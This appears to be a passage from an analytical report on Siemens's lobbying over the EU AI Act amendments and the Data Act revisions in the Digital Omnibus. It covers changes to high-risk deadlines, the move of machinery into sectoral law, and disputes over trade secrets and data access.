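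In the preface to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, its project manager Asena Soydaş writes that simplification means "more precise regulation" with clear responsibilities and consistent procedures, not deregulation.

EDRi and its co-signatories doubted that the EU would keep the two apart. They welcomed efforts to make the digital rules more coherent, but saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. As a precedent, they pointed mainly to the Commission's first omnibus earlier in 2025, which they believed had gone far beyond its stated aims and gutted the EU's corporate sustainability laws. They wanted any proposal to come with a full impact assessment and a public consultation.

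They also responded to the industry's best argument for delay, which was that companies could not comply without standards. According to EDRi, industry was itself mainly responsible for the standards being late. The letter does not show this, although companies do have a large role in writing technical standards. Even if it is true, a small machine builder with no seat on a standards committee would still have to comply without them.

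The letter is weakest on the kind of product Siemens makes. Its signatories were mainly concerned with fundamental rights and consumer protection, which are more obviously at stake when an employer uses AI to screen applicants than when a robot arm stops for a worker. They did not discuss whether machinery law would protect that worker just as well. But Busch and Klein had called for revising the AI Act in general, not only for machines.

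## What has Siemens sought since, and what did lawmakers change?

On 19 November 2025, four months after Busch and Klein's interview, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers finished the part on the AI Act in eight months but are still working on the part on data, which is the subject of Siemens's only detailed paper on either law.

The Council settled its position on the AI Act amendments on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed later that month, according to a timeline on Mondaq. The two then negotiated in a trilogue, which also includes the Commission. They failed to agree in April but reached a deal in the night of 6 to 7 May. Siemens was most outspoken in the weeks around the failed April talks.

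### The Hanover statement and the chief executives' letter

At the Hanover trade fair in April 2026, Busch linked the rules to Siemens's investments. The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026) gives two versions of what he said. In one, which left lawmakers more room to change the outcome, Siemens would prioritize the United States and China for its AI investments if the EU did not adapt its rules. In the other, most of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, with no condition attached.

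Outsiders can hardly check the claim. They would need to know how many years the €1 billion covers, what Siemens counts as industrial AI, and how the company would have divided the money under other rules, which nobody can observe. The lobby register doesn't help, because it does not cover investments. Even if most of the money goes to the United States, Siemens has other reasons to invest there, such as a large market and many AI engineers.

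Busch complained about both the AI Act and the Data Act, but lawmakers have so far changed only the AI Act. If Siemens published regional figures showing a shift towards Europe after July 2026, that would be some evidence that the rules mattered. Busch could still blame the Data Act if there were no shift, so the figures would be only a rough test.

In early May, just before the negotiators met again, seven chief executives published an open letter. heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* lists their companies as Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The letter was closer to Busch's position than the one he had declined to sign in 2025, because it called for radically simpler digital rules and for industrial AI to be freed from overlapping requirements. It also called for better protection of intellectual property and a reform of merger law.

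The TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, disagreed. It warned that moving high-risk AI into separate sectoral laws would leave a regulatory vacuum and then a patchwork of rules. Its members earn money from assessing products, so they have an interest in strict testing rules, but lawmakers took the risk of a vacuum seriously enough to address it in the final text.

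### What changed in the AI Act

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Lawmakers hurried because the first high-risk duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities. Oppenhoff's *Focus IT&C* (2026), a law firm's newsletter written before the final text was published, describes both dates as outer limits that the Commission could bring forward once standards were ready. The published text sets the dates without that option.

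Lawmakers also clarified the rules for existing models. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. It loses this protection if it significantly changes the design. Industrial products often stay on sale for many years, so this may help some manufacturers as much as the extra year does.

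For machinery, lawmakers changed more than the date. Recital 42 sets out the new arrangement:

1. The Machinery Regulation moves from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer bind machine builders directly.
2. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight, as well as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.
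3. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

The camera system that stops a robot's arm when a worker gets too close may count as high-risk. If it does, its maker will still need suitable training data and human oversight, but these duties will be in machinery law. Siemens and its customers therefore get one main set of rules. Whether those rules are lighter will depend largely on how the Commission words the new requirements.

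Oppenhoff instead believes that machinery leaves the AI Act's high-risk regime only once the Commission has added AI rules to the sectoral law. Recital 42 contains no such condition. Under the recital, the 2028 deadline serves "to avoid a legal gap", which suggests that a gap could open if the Commission were late.

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Recital 7 excludes AI that solely improves performance, convenience or service efficiency. This should make it easier to show that ordinary maintenance software is not high-risk. But a component whose failure would endanger someone, such as software that monitors a robot's brake, still counts as a safety component.

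Other Siemens products gained less, since trains were already under Section B and medical devices stay in Section A. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit for Section A products because the sectoral law already protects people equally well.

Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) welcomed the deal as a good signal for AI in production and mechanical engineering because it avoids duplicate testing and paperwork. But the association thought the compromise fell short of what was possible and necessary.

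### Siemens's paper on the Data Act

In 2023, when the Data Act was still a draft, Siemens and SAP were already among the companies warning the Commission that compulsory data sharing would put trade secrets at risk.

Siemens developed the argument in *The Data Act* (2026), a 12-page paper dated 22 June. According to the Lobbyregister's *Digital Omnibus / Änderung der Verordnung (EU) 2023/2854 (Data Act)* (2026), the company sent the paper to the Chancellery on 29 June, and the entry with the paper dates from 24 August. The register item also refers to the German law that implements the Data Act, but that law had already entered into force on 30 May, so the paper must have been meant for the EU negotiations.

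Siemens makes five main demands:

- The rules on access to product data (Chapter II) and on switching cloud providers (Chapter VI) should not apply between businesses.
- Manufacturers should be able to charge users for access to data, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Trade secrets, and any data from which someone could derive them, should be exempt from sharing.
- Manufacturers should be able to use non-personal product data without a contract with the user, and pass them to third parties for legitimate purposes.
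- The switching rules should not cover industrial software that customers use over the internet ("software as a service"), or at the very least not customised versions of it.

The first demand would make most of the others unnecessary for Siemens, which sells mainly to businesses, so the others are presumably fallbacks. But Siemens did not restrict its amendments on charging and data use to business customers. If lawmakers adopted the whole package, Chapter II would remain in force only for consumers, and a washing machine maker could charge a household for data about its own appliance, which Siemens probably did not intend.

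The first demand also goes too far on cloud services. Most large cloud customers are businesses, so the exclusion would remove nearly all of Chapter VI, including Siemens's own right to leave a large cloud provider. In its explanation, Siemens offers the more moderate alternative of keeping the rules for basic infrastructure such as storage and computing power.

The demand on trade secrets is the easiest to compare with the Commission's proposal.

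| | Commission's proposal for Article 4(8) | Siemens's replacement for Article 4(6) to (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The manufacturer shares the data and may refuse only in exceptional circumstances | "Trade secrets shall be preserved and do not have to be disclosed" |
| What the manufacturer must show | That serious economic damage is highly likely, or that there is a high risk of the secret reaching companies in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection | That someone could retrieve a trade secret from the data |
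| When it must share sensitive data | Whenever it cannot show this | Only once it has agreed confidentiality measures with the user and both have put them in place |
| Checks on a refusal | Written reasons for the user, and notice to the authority | None |

If a factory owner asked for detailed torque readings from a motor, the Commission's text would require the manufacturer to show why releasing those readings would do serious harm. Under Siemens's text, it would be enough that an expert could use the readings to work out a secret about the motor's control software, which may be true of almost any detailed machine data. Siemens has a point, though, that no court can make a secret confidential again after a competitor has learned it.

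Several headings in the paper's annex mistakenly give the AI Act's number above amendments to the Data Act. The paper contains no amendments to the AI Act. Its main text exempts cloud contracts signed up to 25 September 2025, while the annex uses 12 September, the date in the Commission's proposal.

### Sensors in trains and buildings

Siemens's most concrete example concerns sensors, since modern trains and buildings need thousands of them. Siemens says a company must continuously check, for each signal, how it captures the data, what the accompanying descriptions contain, which data the law covers and whether access is secure. It expects millions of separate reviews across tens of thousands of products. It concludes that manufacturers will install fewer sensors and that infrastructure will become less efficient.

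Part of this burden is real, because a manufacturer has to know which signals it holds and describe them well enough for someone else to use them. For data from buildings, it must also separate personal from non-personal data, because occupancy sensors can reveal when a particular person is at work. Opening access to a building's control system also creates security risks.

The step to "millions" is much weaker. A fleet of 100 identical trains with 2,000 sensors each has 200,000 sensors, but the manufacturer can describe the 2,000 signals once for the whole model and update the description when the design changes. Many of those sensors will also be the same type. Chapter II also does not cover signals that would take disproportionate effort to obtain.

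Siemens gives no cost per sensor and doesn't name any product it has removed sensors from. It also has a commercial reason to keep them. A sensor that predicts a door failure can save a rail operator from cancelling a service, and the operator will pay for that whether or not it has a legal right to the readings. If the paperwork is the problem, common data formats or a lighter duty for trivial signals would address it more directly than abolishing data access between businesses.

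### Are contracts enough?

Siemens argues more broadly that businesses already share data through contracts, so the law solves a problem that exists only for consumers. As an example, the paper links to a press release about the data alliance Siemens agreed with machine builders in 2025.

The alliance is good evidence that industrial companies can pool data voluntarily when each expects to gain. It also shows that they can do so under the Data Act, which became law before they agreed to form the alliance. But its members are manufacturers, and the right of access under Chapter II usually belongs to the factory owner who runs the machine. An agreement between manufacturers does not by itself give them that owner's permission, nor does it help an independent repair firm that competes with one of them.

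Siemens maintains that business markets lack the imbalances of consumer markets. This is plausible for a carmaker that buys thousands of robots, but much less so for a workshop with 12 employees. A small factory may be able to choose between several suppliers before it buys a press, but it may then depend on the one it chose for 15 years. If the contract did not mention data, or the owner did not understand the data clause, the press's manufacturer can keep the machine's readings, which helps it keep much of the repair business.

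Even VDMA, the machine builders' association, tells farmers that the Data Act gives them more rights to the data from their machines and sensors. In the car trade, the question is whether such rights work in practice. In *One year of the Data Act* (2026), FIGIEFA, which represents independent distributors of car parts, announced an October 2026 event where the data company CARUSO was to present an assessment of more than 25 vehicle manufacturers, examining whether the data needed for 12 practical uses were available. Independent repairers have similar problems getting data from cars and factory machines.

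EDRi (2026) opposes all of the data part of the Digital Omnibus. If lawmakers go ahead, the network wants them to preserve user control and fair competition, and it fears that simplification will "disguise a shift in power". Siemens would answer that the Data Act itself shifted power from manufacturers to users, which is accurate and was the law's purpose.

Siemens also argues that non-European competitors can train AI freely on machine data while European companies must negotiate for permission. But the Data Act applies to products sold in the EU wherever their manufacturer is based. An American company needs the same permission for a machine in Stuttgart, and Siemens does not need it under the Data Act for a machine in Texas. European manufacturers are at a disadvantage only to the extent that a larger share of their customers are in Europe.

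Siemens has a stronger case when it complains that the law treats product data more strictly than personal data. EU data protection law sometimes lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The Data Act has no equivalent rule for machine data, such as a motor's readings. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council now wants to state explicitly that legitimate interest can cover AI training on personal data. But under a Council compromise text analysed in Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, a manufacturer would still need the user's licence for machine data.

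The contrast is odd, but it matters less in practice than it may seem. People can object to the use of their personal data, and a manufacturer can add a data clause to its sales contract far more easily than it could get consent from millions of people. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* recommends replacing the provisions on manufacturers' use of data with a separate one, so Siemens is not alone in finding them unsatisfactory.

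### Where the Data Act stands in December 2026

The Data Act is unchanged. The member states agreed their position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, but talks with Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has agreed its own. It plans to do so in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Cornelißen reports that the German government's main criticism was weak protection of trade secrets, which is also one of Siemens's main complaints. Rudl also mentions the government's resistance to new cookie rules and its wish for an impact assessment. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France as also wanting stronger protection of trade secrets.

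Austria's published demands come even closer to Siemens's paper. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026) lists better protection of trade secrets, proportionate duties on cloud switching and easier use of non-personal product data for AI. But Austria also wanted data access to remain effective and did not ask to exclude businesses from it.

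The compromise text that Greenberg Traurig analysed would make refusals easier. A manufacturer would have to show that serious damage was "likely" rather than "highly likely", and would no longer have to show exceptional circumstances. In a joint business statement published by the Czech industry confederation, SP ČR (2026), the signatories still found this kind of case-by-case proof too burdensome and wanted trade secrets excluded altogether. But the Czech government objected, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU, that wider exemptions would undermine the main principles of the Data Act.

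Parliament may be harder for Siemens to persuade. Brando Benifei, the legal affairs committee's rapporteur, wanted refusal to remain a last resort, after technical and contractual safeguards, in a draft opinion for the European Parliament (2026). The internal market committee's draft would also require authorities to review refusals quickly, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Both drafts would delete the proposed exemptions for older cloud contracts, partly because providers could relabel standard software as "custom-made" to keep customers from leaving. The two lead committees did not address trade secrets in their joint draft, so Parliament's final position is still open.

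The table compares Siemens's demands with the law in December 2026 and with the changes still under negotiation.

| What Siemens asked for | Law in December 2026 | Changes under negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| A moratorium on the AI Act, the Data Act and similar rules | No moratorium. High-risk duties under the AI Act start in December 2027 and August 2028; the Data Act applies | None |
| No double regulation of industrial AI | Largely met for machinery, where the Commission must write equivalent rules by August 2028. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act | The Commission still has to draft the machinery rules and specify which duties it can limit for other products |
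| No compulsory data access between businesses | Not met: business users have the same right of access as consumers | Neither the Commission nor the Council compromise would exclude businesses |
| Payment from users for data access | Not met: access is free for the user, though a third party may have to pay | The Commission did not propose this |
| A full exemption for trade secrets | Not met: manufacturers can refuse only case by case, in exceptional circumstances | The Council compromise would make refusal easier; two draft opinions in Parliament would keep it a last resort |
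| Use of product data without a contract with the user | Not met: a contract is necessary | The Council compromise would keep this requirement |
| No switching rules for industrial software as a service | Not met, apart from an existing exception for fully bespoke services | The Commission and Council would exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025; two draft opinions in Parliament would not |
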